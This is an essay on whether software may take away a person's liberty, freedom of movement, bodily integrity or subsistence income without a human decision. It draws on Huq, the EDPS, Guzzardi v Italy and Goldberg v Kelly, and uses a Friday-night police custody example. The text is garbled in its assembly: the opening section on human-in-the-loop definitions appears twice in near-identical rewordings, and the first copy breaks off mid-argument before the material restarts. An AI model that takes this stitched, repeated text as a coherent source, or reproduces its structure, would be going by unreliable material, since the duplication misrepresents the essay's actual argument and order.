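# Whether Algorithms May Deprive People of Liberty, Movement, Bodily Integrity or Basic Income Without a Human Decision

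## What it means to have a human in the loop

Governments use software to help decide who stays in custody, who may travel, whose body officials may interfere with and whose welfare payments stop. A right to a human decision is a claim to have a person rather than a machine decide one's case. *The right to human decision* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed some version of this right, though their proposals have drawn little public attention.

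In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq named the loss of liberty, freedom of movement, bodily integrity or basic income as arguably the most compelling case for such a right. A deprivation takes one of these from a particular person through a decision that the person cannot refuse. Basic income here means the money someone needs to subsist, including welfare payments the state has already awarded, not a fixed sum paid to every citizen. Huq nonetheless rejected a general right to a human decision because he thought people would do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine.

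In a hypothetical case, police arrest a man for a minor theft late on a Friday night, and the court does not sit until Monday. Software at the station uses his record to score the risk that he will miss his court date. If the score is above a threshold, he spends the weekend in a cell; otherwise, he goes home with a date to appear. The police could include a human at several points in this process.

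| Where the person stands | What the person does | What happens to a high-scoring man if that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone's arrest | Sets the threshold for everybody | The software runs on the threshold it already has, and he goes to the cell |
| Between the score and the cell | Approves or refuses each detention | He goes home |
| Watching the software at work | Can interrupt a detention | He goes to the cell |
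| After the cell door closes | Hears an appeal | He stays until Monday |
| Nowhere in his case | Has no part in it | He stays until Monday |

A human is in the loop when the decision takes effect only after a person has made or approved it. In the table, only the officer who approves each detention meets that test. The officer who watches and can interrupt is on the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes such people as supervisors who step in only when necessary. Everyone else is out of the loop. The official who set the threshold never sees the man, and the judge who hears the appeal sees him only after he has been detained for part of the weekend. The right-hand column shows why the distinction between "in" and "on" matters. When the officer is busy or asleep, the state misses a detention it wanted if approval is required, but the man loses his liberty if the officer can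 only interrupt.

Writers define "human in the loop" differently. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone who takes part in a particular decision made with an algorithm, including an officer who only monitors it. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* applies the label to a European right to ask for human intervention in a machine's decision. An official who promises a human in the loop may therefore mean that somebody approved a detention, or only that somebody will review it if the detainee complains. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that academic papers, sales material and working systems rarely make clear how the promised human oversight will happen.

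An agency can also require human approval only for decisions that go against the person. *AllotNet* (2026), a design for distributing humanitarian aid, lets software queue cases for a person to review but forbids it to reject anyone on its own. Police could similarly let software release people on its own but require an officer to approve every detention. If most people received low risk scores, this would still save most of the staff time that full automation would.

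### When the human only signs

Suppose the police choose approval, and an officer now looks at each score before anyone goes to a cell. The software has become decision support, meaning that it supplies a score, flag or recommendation to a person who formally decides. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for personal data in the EU's own institutions, this formal role does not by itself make the decision a human one. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that the software has already determined which data matter and drawn inferences from them before a recommendation reaches the screen. An officer who then accepts the output because a machine produced it adds nothing to the decision. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Some writers call the resulting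 arrangement "quasi-automation".

In 2017, Durham Constabulary in England deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS account doesn't give a figure for how often they departed from it, so it is better evidence that the scores influenced officers than that officers had stopped deciding.

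Nominal review is human approval that in practice almost never changes the algorithm's output. Judging review by its results can mislead, because a conscientious officer checking a very accurate tool would also change almost nothing. To tell that officer from one who approves everything without checking, an inspector would have to know what each of them looked at, how long they took and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the score. The inspector could use four conditions that the EDPS takes from work by Sterz and colleagues. At the police station, the officer needs a working means of overriding the score, the information behind it, the freedom to depart from it, and the intention to treat the man fairly. If any of these is missing, the officer's presence protects him less than it seems to. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where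 the risk to people's rights is high, as it plainly is when someone could spend a weekend in a cell.

A solely automated decision is one that takes effect with no meaningful human involvement in the individual case. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses nearly the same words and lets a minister define what counts as meaningful. Because the involvement must be meaningful, a detention order that an officer signs without reading is still solely automated. If any human involvement were enough, a police force could avoid the rules on automation by having someone sign each decision.

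### Simple rules and learned models

The software in the example could be very plain. It might add points for each hearing the man has missed and more points if he has no fixed address, and order a cell when the total passes a limit. A clerk could do the same sum on paper. Or it could be a learned model. In the commonest method, supervised learning, engineers give a program the records of many people arrested in the past, together with what each of them did afterwards, and the program fits a function *f* to the pattern. For a new record *x* the score is *f*(*x*), and the station's rule is

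detain if *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*,

where *t* is the threshold. The points system has the same form. What differs is where *f* came from. Somebody chose the points one by one and could defend them or be embarrassed by them. Nobody chose the weights inside the learned model, though people chose the records, the outcome to predict and the threshold.

Huq cautions that a learned score captures correlation, not causation. An officer can learn from a high score that people with similar records have often missed court, but not why this man would.

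Huq confines his argument to machine learning, which is reasonable for his purpose but too narrow for deprivations in general. Crootof and colleagues use "algorithm" for everything from simple automation to artificial intelligence, and the EDPS also includes systems that run on predefined rules. The wider usage is better here because simple rules have done a lot of the damage. A law limited to machine learning would not have covered Australia's Robodebt scheme, which from 2016 to 2019 matched tax office income data against what welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff under pressure to process notices in volume passed many of them without proper review.

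### Three forms of the right

*The right to human decision* sorts the main proposals into three: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to have a human decide instead of a machine, and a right to exclude machines entirely from certain kinds of decision. These rights differ in what they do in practice, not only in how strong they are.

With a right of appeal, the software decides and the man then asks a person to review the decision. How well this protects him depends on how soon that person is available and whether the appeal suspends the detention in the meantime. If it doesn't, he waits in the cell instead of at home, and a reviewer who arrives on Monday morning can correct the file only after he has spent the weekend there.

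A detainee who opts out gets a human decision from the start, but he has to know that software would otherwise decide. The EDPS notes that people are not always aware of this, and a man at a custody desk at midnight is badly placed to ask. The value of opting out also depends on the alternative the state provides. If no magistrate is on duty until Monday, refusing the software may mean waiting in a cell until then, and a man with a low risk score would be foolish to opt out. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, treating an appeal as a form of voice and an opt-out as a form of exit.

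A ban on automated decisions binds the police whether or not the person affected knows his rights. Some bans are very broad. Huq recounts that a French law of 1978 barred courts from basing any judgment of human conduct on automated processing that profiled the person, which ruled out using such processing even as advice. Other bans are narrower. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision at its two highest levels of impact but allows software to assist.

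Legislators do not keep the forms apart. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right "not to be subject to" certain solely automated decisions. Huq reads that, on its face, as an opt-out. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports a general assumption that it works as a prohibition in principle. And where a company escapes the prohibition by relying on consent or a contract, the person gets a right to human intervention and to contest the outcome, which is an appeal. A lawyer could find all three forms in one article. (It would not help the man in the cell, since the Regulation leaves out criminal investigations.)

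### A dispute about timing

All three forms assume that we can tell a machine's decision from a human one, but Huq doubts that any decision is purely a machine's. People design the tool, making choices that the mathematics does not settle, such as which type of model suits the data, and they maintain it once it is built. They also select and label the records it learns from. Those records are products of human conduct, so a history of biased arrests can produce biased scores. Even in the last row of the table, where nobody has any part in the man's case, somebody decided that missing court was the outcome to predict and that a high score should mean a weekend in a cell.

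Crootof and colleagues reach the same view in writing about regulation, using the example of a lift. The lift is fully automated if the task is moving the car up and down, but the passenger does most of the deciding if the task includes choosing the floor. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on where someone draws the loop, and drawing it narrowly has drawbacks. The paper cites Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, who observed that Article 22 covers only a final decision with significant effects and can miss the automated steps before it. If the station's software also scheduled some prisoners' video hearings for Saturday and others' for Monday, it would determine who spent the weekend in custody, even though a judge decided every case.

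A right to some human involvement, at any stage and of any quality, is worthless because every system already satisfies it. A right to a decision made without machines would be meaningful, but it goes much further than most of the proposals. Huq instead defines the right by when people are involved. It must require human judgment after the machine has classified the particular person. The engineer who tuned the model beforehand does not count, however careful she was, because she was not judging that person.

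I find no fault with that as far as it goes, but "after" has to be read with care.

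## What it means to have a human in the loop

Governments use software to help decide who stays in custody, who may travel, whose body officials may interfere with and whose welfare payments stop. A right to a human decision is a claim to have a person rather than a machine decide one's case. *The right to human decision* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed some version of it, though their proposals have drawn little public attention.

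In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq wrote that the case for such a right is arguably most compelling when someone could lose liberty, freedom of movement, bodily integrity or basic income. To deprive someone of one of these is to take it from that particular person by a decision they cannot refuse. Basic income here means the money a person needs to subsist, including welfare payments the state has already awarded, and not a fixed sum paid to every citizen. Huq rejected a general right to a human decision, however, and thought a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would usually serve people better.

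In a hypothetical case, police arrest a man for a minor theft late on a Friday night, and the court does not sit until Monday. Software at the station uses his record to score the risk that he will miss his court date. If the score is above a threshold, he spends the weekend in a cell; otherwise, he goes home with a date to appear. The police could put a person at several points in this process.

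| Where the person stands | What the person does | What happens to a high-scoring man if that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone's arrest | Sets the threshold for everybody | The software runs on the threshold it already has, and he goes to the cell |
| Between the score and the cell | Approves or refuses each detention | He goes home |
| Watching the software at work | Can interrupt a detention | He goes to the cell |
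| After the cell door closes | Hears an appeal | He stays until Monday |
| Nowhere in his case | Has no part in it | He stays until Monday |

A human is in the loop when the decision takes effect only after a person has made or approved it. In the table, only the officer who approves each detention meets that test. The officer who watches and can interrupt is on the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes such people as supervisors who step in only when necessary. Everyone else is out of the loop. The official who set the threshold never sees the man, and the judge who hears the appeal sees him after he has lost part of his weekend. As the right-hand column shows, the difference between "in" and "on" matters when the officer is busy or asleep, because the man is then detained unless his detention requires the officer's approval.

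Writers define the term differently. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count any individual who takes part in a particular decision alongside an algorithm, including an officer who watches over it. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* applies the label to a European right to ask for human intervention in a machine's decision. So an official who promises a human in the loop may mean that somebody approved a detention, or only that somebody will review it if the detained person complains. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticizes academic papers, sales material and working systems for rarely making clear how the promised human oversight will happen.

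An agency can also require human approval for only one outcome, such as refusing aid or detaining someone. *AllotNet* (2026), a design for distributing humanitarian aid, lets software queue cases for a person to review but forbids it to reject anyone on its own. A police equivalent would let software release people on its own but require an officer to approve every detention. No one would be detained on a score alone, and if most people scored low, the police would still save most of the staff time that full automation would save.

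### When the human only signs

Suppose the police choose approval, and an officer now looks at each score before anyone goes to a cell. The software has become decision support, meaning that it supplies a score, flag or recommendation to a person who formally decides. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for personal data in the EU's own institutions, this formal role does not in itself make the decision a human one. The EDPS points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the software has already separated relevant from irrelevant data and drawn inferences before a recommendation reaches the screen. An officer who then accepts the output because a machine produced it adds nothing to the decision. That officer is showing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Some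 writers call the resulting arrangement "quasi-automation".

In 2017, Durham Constabulary in England deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS gives no figure for how often they departed from it, so its account is better evidence that the scores influenced officers than that officers had stopped deciding.

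Nominal review is human approval that in practice almost never changes the algorithm's output. This definition can mislead, because a conscientious officer checking a very accurate tool would also change almost nothing. To tell that officer from one who approves everything without checking, an inspector would have to know what each of them looked at, how long they took and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the score. The inspector could also use four conditions that the EDPS borrows from Sterz and colleagues. The officer at the police station needs a working means of overriding the score, the information behind it, the freedom to depart from it, and the intention to treat the man fairly. If any of these is missing, the officer's presence protects him less than it seems to. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's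 rights is high, as it clearly is when someone could spend a weekend in a cell.

A solely automated decision is one that takes effect with no meaningful human involvement in the individual case. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses nearly the same words, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports, and lets a minister define what counts as meaningful. Because the involvement must be meaningful, a detention order that an officer signs without reading is still solely automated. If any human involvement were enough, a police force could avoid the rules on automation by having someone sign each decision.

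### Simple rules and learned models

The software in the example could be very plain. It might add points for each hearing the man has missed and more points if he has no fixed address, and order a cell when the total reaches a limit. A clerk could do the same sum on paper. Or it could be a learned model. In supervised learning, a common method, engineers give a program the records of many people whom the police arrested in the past, together with what each of them did afterwards, and the program fits a function *f* to the pattern. For a new record *x* the score is *f*(*x*), and the station's rule is

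detain if *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*,

where *t* is the threshold. The points system has the same form. What differs is where *f* came from. Somebody chose the points one by one and could defend them or be embarrassed by them. Nobody chose the weights inside the learned model, though people chose the records, the outcome to predict and the threshold.

Huq cautions that a learned score captures correlation, not cause. An officer can learn from a high score that people with similar records have often missed court, but not why this man would.

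Huq confines his argument to machine learning, which is reasonable for his purpose but too narrow for deprivations in general. Crootof and colleagues use "algorithm" for everything from simple automation to artificial intelligence, and the EDPS also includes systems that run on predefined rules. The wider usage is better because simple rules have done a lot of the damage. A law limited to machine learning would not have covered Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. The scheme matched tax office income data against what welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff under pressure to process notices in volume passed many of them without proper review.

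### Three forms of the right

*The right to human decision* sorts the main proposals into three: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of the machine and have a human decide instead, and a right to exclude machines entirely from certain kinds of decision. These rights would have quite different effects on Friday night, though they can look like weaker and stronger versions of one protection.

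With a right of appeal, software decides to detain a man, and he can then ask a person to review the decision. How much this protects him depends on when a reviewer is available and whether the appeal suspends the detention. If it does, he waits at home. Otherwise he waits in a cell, and a reviewer who arrives on Monday morning can correct the file only after the man has spent the weekend there.

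*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) borrows Albert Hirschman's terms to describe an appeal as a form of voice and an opt-out as a form of exit. A detained man who opts out gets a human decision from the start, but he has to know that software would otherwise decide. The EDPS notes that people are not always aware of this, and a man at a custody desk at midnight is in no position to investigate. A human also has to be available. If no magistrate is on duty until Monday, opting out may mean waiting in a cell until one arrives, and a man with a low risk score would be foolish to do it.

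A ban on automated decisions binds the police whether or not the person affected knows his rights, and he does not have to do anything to invoke it. Such a ban can be very broad. Huq recounts that a French law of 1978 barred courts from resting any judgment of human conduct on automated processing that profiled the person, which rules out using such processing even as advice. Canada's directive on automated decisions is narrower. It requires a human to make the final decision at its two highest levels of impact but still allows software to assist, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports.

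Legislators do not keep the forms apart. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right "not to be subject to" certain solely automated decisions. Huq reads that, on its face, as an opt-out. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports a general assumption that it works as a prohibition in principle. And where an organisation gets round the prohibition by relying on consent or a contract, the person gains a right to human intervention and to contest the outcome, which is an appeal. (None of this would help the man in the cell, since the Regulation leaves out criminal investigations.)

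### A dispute about timing

All three forms assume that someone can tell a machine's decision from a human one. Huq doubts that any purely machine decision exists. People design the tool, making choices that no formula settles, such as which type of model suits the data. They also select and label the records it learns from, and those records result from human conduct, so biased arrests can lead to biased scores. People then maintain the tool. Even in the last row of the table, where nobody has any part in the man's case, somebody decided that the tool should predict missed court dates and that a high score should lead to a weekend in a cell.

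Crootof and colleagues, writing about regulation, argue that whether a human is in the loop depends on where someone draws the loop. They use a lift as an example. If the task is moving the car up and down, the lift is fully automatic, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger does most of the deciding. They cite Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, who observed that Article 22 covers only a final decision with significant effects and can miss the automated steps before it. Suppose a police station's software chose which prisoners got a video hearing on Saturday and which waited until Monday. Even if a judge decided every case, the software would have determined who spent the whole weekend in custody.

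A right to some human involvement, at any stage and of any quality, is worthless because every system already satisfies it. Huq instead defines the right by when people take part, requiring human judgment after the machine has classified a particular person. The work of an engineer who tuned the model a year earlier does not count, however careful she was, because she was not judging that person.

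That makes the right coherent, but "after" the classification can mean much later. Both an officer who reads the file at midnight, before the man is locked in a cell, and a judge who reads it on Monday would satisfy Huq's test, though the difference would matter a great deal to the man.

The software at the station has power over him because a number it produces can get him locked in. Algorithmic authority would also require that the algorithm have the standing to settle what happens to people, so that he had reason to accept the result as well as no means of escaping it. Whether a machine could ever have that standing over someone's liberty, movement, body or subsistence depends largely on what the state owes that person and when, including whether a human must decide before the deprivation takes effect or whether review afterwards is enough.

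## Liberty, movement, bodily integrity and basic income: what sets these losses apart

The man in the police cell loses his liberty, one of the four losses on Huq's list. The others are movement, as when an airline turns a traveller away at the gate; bodily integrity, as when nurses hold a patient down for an injection; and basic income, as when a mother's welfare payment does not arrive. It is not obvious what these losses have in common, or where each begins. Software that sets a man's curfew, for example, might take away his liberty or only limit his movement, depending on how many hours the curfew lasts.

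### Confinement and restricted movement

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main UN human rights treaties, protects liberty and security of person in Article 9 and freedom of movement in Article 12. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors the treaty and publishes its interpretation of the articles. Its *General comment No. 35* (2014) defines liberty of person as freedom from confinement of the body, not a general freedom to do as one likes. A city that bans skateboarding, for example, has not deprived anyone of liberty in this sense.

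People can be confined outside prison. The Committee's examples include police custody, house arrest, involuntary hospitalization, confinement to a restricted area of an airport and involuntary transport. Prisoners can also lose further liberty through solitary confinement or physical restraints. But someone who goes to a police station voluntarily, and knows that they are free to leave at any time, is not deprived of liberty.

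Article 12 protects the right of anyone lawfully in a country to move around it and choose where to live, and the right of anyone to leave any country, including their own. A state also may not arbitrarily stop people from entering their own country. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) calls liberty of movement indispensable to a person's free development. The article gives nobody a general right to enter someone else's country, so a foreigner whose visa application fails loses none of these rights. Software that sorts visa applications therefore does not take away movement under this definition, even when a great deal depends on the visa.

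The Committee separates the two losses by severity, since confinement restricts a person's motion more severely, and within a narrower space, than interference with movement does. That leaves much room for argument, as an Italian case shows. In 1975 a court in Milan ordered a suspected mafioso named Guzzardi to live on Asinara, an island off Sardinia that was mostly a prison. He stayed for more than sixteen months in an area of about 2.5 square kilometres. He could leave his house between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., and his wife and son lived with him most of the time. But he had to report to the authorities twice a day, tell them whom he wanted to telephone, and get permission for any trip off the island.

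In *Guzzardi v Italy* (1980), Italy argued that confining Guzzardi to an island only restricted where he could go. Italy had not ratified the separate protocol that protects movement, so it could have broken the European Convention on Human Rights only by depriving him of liberty. The European Court of Human Rights decided that the conditions of his life on the island did deprive him of liberty when taken together, though no single condition was enough. The Court held that deprivation and restriction differ in degree or intensity, not in nature, and that judges must look at the type, duration, effects and manner of implementation of the measure. It also admitted that some borderline cases are a matter of pure opinion.

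Two dissenting judges objected to different parts of this reasoning. Gerald Fitzmaurice thought that a separate protocol on movement would be pointless if liberty covered severe restrictions on movement. He also found it absurd to condemn Italy for its treatment of Guzzardi when it could lawfully have treated him more harshly by holding him in prison on suspicion. Denise Bindschedler-Robert doubted that the difference was only one of degree, because Guzzardi could spend his time as he chose and lived with his family, which prisoners cannot do. Fitzmaurice's point about the protocol is a good reason to read "liberty" narrowly. But it doesn't produce a clear boundary, and he himself accepted that harsh enough conditions can turn a restriction into a deprivation.

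Guzzardi later had to live in Force, on the mainland. The European Commission of Human Rights, which screened complaints at the time, rejected his complaint about conditions there as inadmissible. The name of an order is therefore a poor guide to what it takes from someone. The hours, boundaries and reporting times matter more, and software can adjust settings like these.

An ankle tag with a curfew could take away a person's liberty or only restrict his movement. Guzzardi's nine-hour night curfew was one of many restrictions on him, so a man who wears a tag and stays in for the same nine hours, but goes where he likes by day, has probably lost only some freedom of movement. The UN Human Rights Committee, however, refers to British control orders with curfews of up to sixteen hours when it gives house arrest as an example of lost liberty. Neither the court in Guzzardi nor the Committee sets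 the number of hours at which a curfew becomes confinement. Suppose software adds two hours to the man's curfew for every recorded breach. Four breaches would take him from nine hours to seventeen. If the law required human approval only for detention, an agency could treat each increase as a minor change to his curfew, and he could end up under house arrest without anyone having decided to put him there.

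A no-fly listing can at most take away a person's freedom of movement, because it does not confine them. How much it takes away depends on where they are. Someone in Paris can take a train to Lyon, but someone on a remote island may have no other way off it, and a citizen abroad may be unable to get home. The listing could still be lawful. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27*, a state may restrict travel within or out of a country if the restriction has a basis in law, is necessary for a purpose such as national security, and is consistent with the person's other rights. It makes little difference if an airline employee turns the passenger away instead of an official, because the Committee expects states to protect movement from private interference too. If border police then keep the passenger in a closed part of the airport, she has also lost her liberty.

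### Injections and care hours

Article 9 also protects security of person, which the UN Human Rights Committee describes as freedom from injury to the body and mind, or bodily and mental integrity. The loss of bodily integrity has to include physical interference without consent as well as injury, because a correctly prescribed drug may improve a patient's health even when she is forced to take it. A forced blood sample would also count, although it does little harm. A hospital that detains a patient and medicates her without her consent takes away both her liberty and her bodily integrity, and a tribunal might reasonably approve the detention but refuse the medication, or the reverse.

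Even when software orders an injection or a detention, a person has to give the injection or lock the cell. But a nurse who must carry out whatever the system orders has no part in the decision, so her involvement doesn't make it a human one. Stopping a welfare payment doesn't require anyone to carry it out, since the computer that flags the case can also cancel the transfer.

A cut in home-care hours is the hardest case to classify. Suppose software reassesses a woman who cannot get out of bed unaided and reduces her help from eight hours a day to four. Nobody touches or confines her, though she now spends most of the day in one room. The Committee requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats to life or bodily integrity, so a cut that put her in obvious danger might violate her security of person. But it also says this right does not cover every risk to health, and a smaller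 cut would probably fall outside it. She has not lost basic income either, if that means money. Articles 9 and 12 mostly protect people from interference, but she has lost help. Huq's list therefore leaves out a loss that may well be worse than some it includes.

### Money to live on

An agency can take away someone's basic income by stopping a benefit she depends on or by recovering a debt. A demand for repayment, such as a Robodebt notice, becomes a deprivation once the repayments take money she needs for food or rent.

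Someone whose first application for welfare is refused has not suffered a deprivation, because she never had the payment. The distinction between refusing a payment and stopping one is easy to apply, but the applicant may be just as hungry as the recipient whose payments stopped. The main reason to keep the distinction is that stopping a payment disrupts arrangements the recipient has already made, such as a lease.

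A refused loan is less like these losses, because the lender is usually a private company, the applicant can try another, and he never had the money. Many writers still want a human involved. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) lists credit approval with healthcare, employment and criminal justice among the decisions that people should not leave entirely to automated systems. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) treats custody, sentencing and parole as the clearest examples of decisions that directly affect people's rights and opportunities, but it extends the concern to welfare, housing, credit and insurance. Privacy International's *We may challenge consequential decisions* broadly tests whether a decision has "legal or similarly significant effects".

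A refused mortgage can change someone's life. The broader class is sensible for rights to an explanation or a correction, which are relatively easy to provide. It is less useful for identifying decisions that should require a person, because it would group a refused credit card with a prison sentence. If every lender bought its scores from the same company, the applicant would have no alternative, and the refusal would look more like a deprivation, though he would still have what he had before he applied.

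### What the four have in common

People who group these losses together can point to six features. The state imposes the losses by coercion, the person cannot get the same thing elsewhere, the loss is grave, it takes effect at once, later payment cannot undo it, and other rights depend on what was lost. Few of these features apply equally to all four losses.

| Feature | Liberty | Movement | Bodily integrity | Basic income |
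|---|---|---|---|---|
| State coercion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| No exit | Yes | If there is no other route | Yes | If there is no other money |
| Gravity | Yes | Varies | Varies | Yes, for someone destitute |
| Immediate effect | Yes | From the next journey | Yes | From the next payment |
| Later payment cannot undo it | Yes | Often | Often | Disputed |
| Other rights depend on it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

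State coercion distinguishes these losses less clearly than the top row suggests. A kidnapper's victim loses her liberty as completely as a prisoner does, and the UN Human Rights Committee expects states to protect people from wrongful detention by employers, schools and hospitals as well as by criminals. A state that authorizes a private company to detain people remains responsible for what the company does, so a government could not escape its duties by leaving the software to a prison contractor. Coercion also covers far more than these four losses. A parking fine is coercive, since the driver can't refuse it and the state will eventually enforce it, but hardly anyone thinks it is as serious as a prison sentence.

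A parking fine is not grave enough to belong on this list, but the losses on the list also vary in gravity. The Committee stresses the harm inherent in any deprivation of liberty, which is a reason to treat even a weekend in a cell as grave. A cheek swab and a permanent injury both affect bodily integrity, but only the injury is grave. A no-fly listing may make one person miss a holiday and prevent another from seeing a dying parent.

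How quickly a person loses income or liberty depends partly on the procedure. An agency can announce that a benefit will stop in six weeks, and a court can let a convicted person go home before a sentence begins. An agency that keeps paying while it checks a case may lose some money, but if police release a suspect while they check his file, he may flee, which could defeat the purpose of detaining him. The state can therefore delay the effect of a welfare decision more easily than that of an arrest.

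Courts do award money for lost liberty. Guzzardi received one million lire, which Fitzmaurice described as little more than a token amount, but even a larger award could not have given him back the sixteen months. Money cannot undo an unwanted injection either. A missed flight may be different, because a refund and a later ticket will sometimes fully make up for it.

Liberty, movement, bodily integrity and basic income are most clearly alike in that other rights depend on them. The Committee values liberty and security for their own sake but also observes that governments have historically taken them away to impair other rights. A government that wants to silence a journalist can lock her up. Restrictions on movement can have similar effects. Some stateless people have had to buy official permission to leave their villages, often at a price they could not afford, and limits on their movement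 have kept them from medical care and schooling. Hunger also makes rights hard to exercise. But dependence is a weak way to separate these losses from all others, because someone without schooling or identity papers may also struggle to use her rights.

### Whether basic income belongs

Basic income belongs in this group less clearly than liberty, movement or bodily integrity, and the best-known argument for including it comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New York City residents sued after officials stopped their welfare payments or threatened to. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, though he maintained that he did not use drugs. The city resumed his payments the day after he filed his complaint, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had determined whether he used drugs.

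While the case was under way, the city had a procedure for such disputes. A caseworker discussed her doubts with the recipient and, if they remained, recommended termination to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient received a letter with reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. He could include a written statement. If that official also agreed, the payments stopped immediately. The recipient could have a full hearing in person only after that, and if he won, the state paid back everything it had wrongly withheld.

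The Supreme Court held that this was not enough and that recipients must have a hearing before their payments stop. Its main reason was that an eligible person might otherwise lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". A recipient without other resources would immediately be desperate, and having to find food each day would make it harder for him to challenge the decision. The Court also noted that losing welfare could make someone ineligible for state-financed medical care.

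Repaying lost income may not undo the consequences of having been without it. New York was already making such repayments, so the Court had before it the objection that money, unlike time, can be given back. State rules required a hearing within ten working days of a request and a decision within twelve more, which adds up to over four weeks without an income, and the officials conceded that they did not keep to these limits. A tenant who loses her home in the third week does not get it back when the arrears arrive in the fifth.

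The objection still holds for many other payments. In *Goldberg*, the Court contrasted welfare recipients with blacklisted government contractors, dismissed public employees and taxpayers who lose an exemption, all of whom normally have other means of support while they contest the decision. The Court's reasoning therefore covers a destitute person whose only payment stops, but it would not cover a retired couple with savings who lose a small supplement, even if the same agency and software made both decisions.

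A different objection is that the state uses force to detain someone but not to stop a payment. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, went further and regarded the payments as charity. He thought it implausible to call a promise of charity the recipient's property when the government denied that she was honestly entitled to it. The majority replied that the law entitles qualified people to welfare, and suggested that this entitlement might now be more like property than a gift.

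The majority has the stronger argument about entitlement, because a legislature that sets conditions for a payment has told people that they will receive it if they meet them. The state therefore takes something from an eligible recipient when it stops paying, but this does not show that it is using force. The prospect of police force against a recipient who takes bread from a shop does not show this either, because everyone without money faces it, including people who never applied for welfare. The table therefore leaves in dispute whether withdrawing basic income is coercive.

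Black also objected that the ruling would make the government keep paying people it had never owed anything, and that it would rarely recover the money because they had no property. The majority accepted that the state would probably not get these payments back. But the state can limit the expense by holding hearings promptly, and wrongly stopping a benefit may leave a family without food, which is far worse than the public losing a few weeks of payments. Black's more troubling point was that the majority had weighed the recipient's need against the government's interest without indicating how the next such case would be decided. The home-care case illustrates the problem, since someone could weigh four lost hours of daily help against the budget and decide either way.

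On balance, basic income belongs in the group when the person has nothing else to live on. *Goldberg* gives weaker support to the idea that a human must make the decision. Under New York's procedure, three officials considered a disputed case before the payments stopped, so humans were already involved. The Court objected that the recipient could not appear in person before the official who made the final decision, or question the witnesses against him. It had no reason in 1970 to consider whether a machine could replace that official.

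### Other ways of drawing the class

Huq's exact list of four is hard to find elsewhere, but *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) has a similar one. It lists bail, immigration, welfare eligibility and child protection as areas where human oversight is increasingly nominal, with child protection in place of bodily integrity. It groups these decisions because they belong to what Engin and Hand call the non-delegable core, the public decisions whose legitimacy requires a human to be present in the act of deciding. A decision belongs to the core if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that depends on context and that nobody can fully specify in advance.

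These criteria handle some hard cases well. Reducing a disabled woman's care may have irreversible consequences and requires a judgment about her particular life, so it could qualify even though no one has confined her or stopped her income. Removing a child from his parents would meet every criterion, yet Huq's list oddly omits it. But Engin and colleagues join the criteria with "or", so coercive power alone would be enough to include the parking fine again. They leave others to work out the exact boundary in areas such as criminal justice and welfare. Their account of fundamental rights is more selective, because it covers rights whose violation nobody can adequately remedy afterwards. This is close to the Supreme Court's reason for protecting welfare recipients.

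In *Inherently Human Functions*, Rookard's main test is whether a government function could cause lasting harm to people's well-being that is difficult to remedy. He would reserve such functions for humans and give the groups most affected a large part in filling in the details. His next article covers healthcare access, asylum and immigration detention, according to Loyola University's *Professor Rookard Focuses on Algorithmic Governance in Recent Law Review Articles* (2026). An advantage of this test over a fixed list is that it can include home care without treating care as income. But the word "could" makes the test broad. Most people who spend a weekend in a cell may recover fully, but detention meets the test because it could cause lasting harm. Refusing a loan under a government mortgage scheme might also meet it, because some families would permanently lose the chance of a home.

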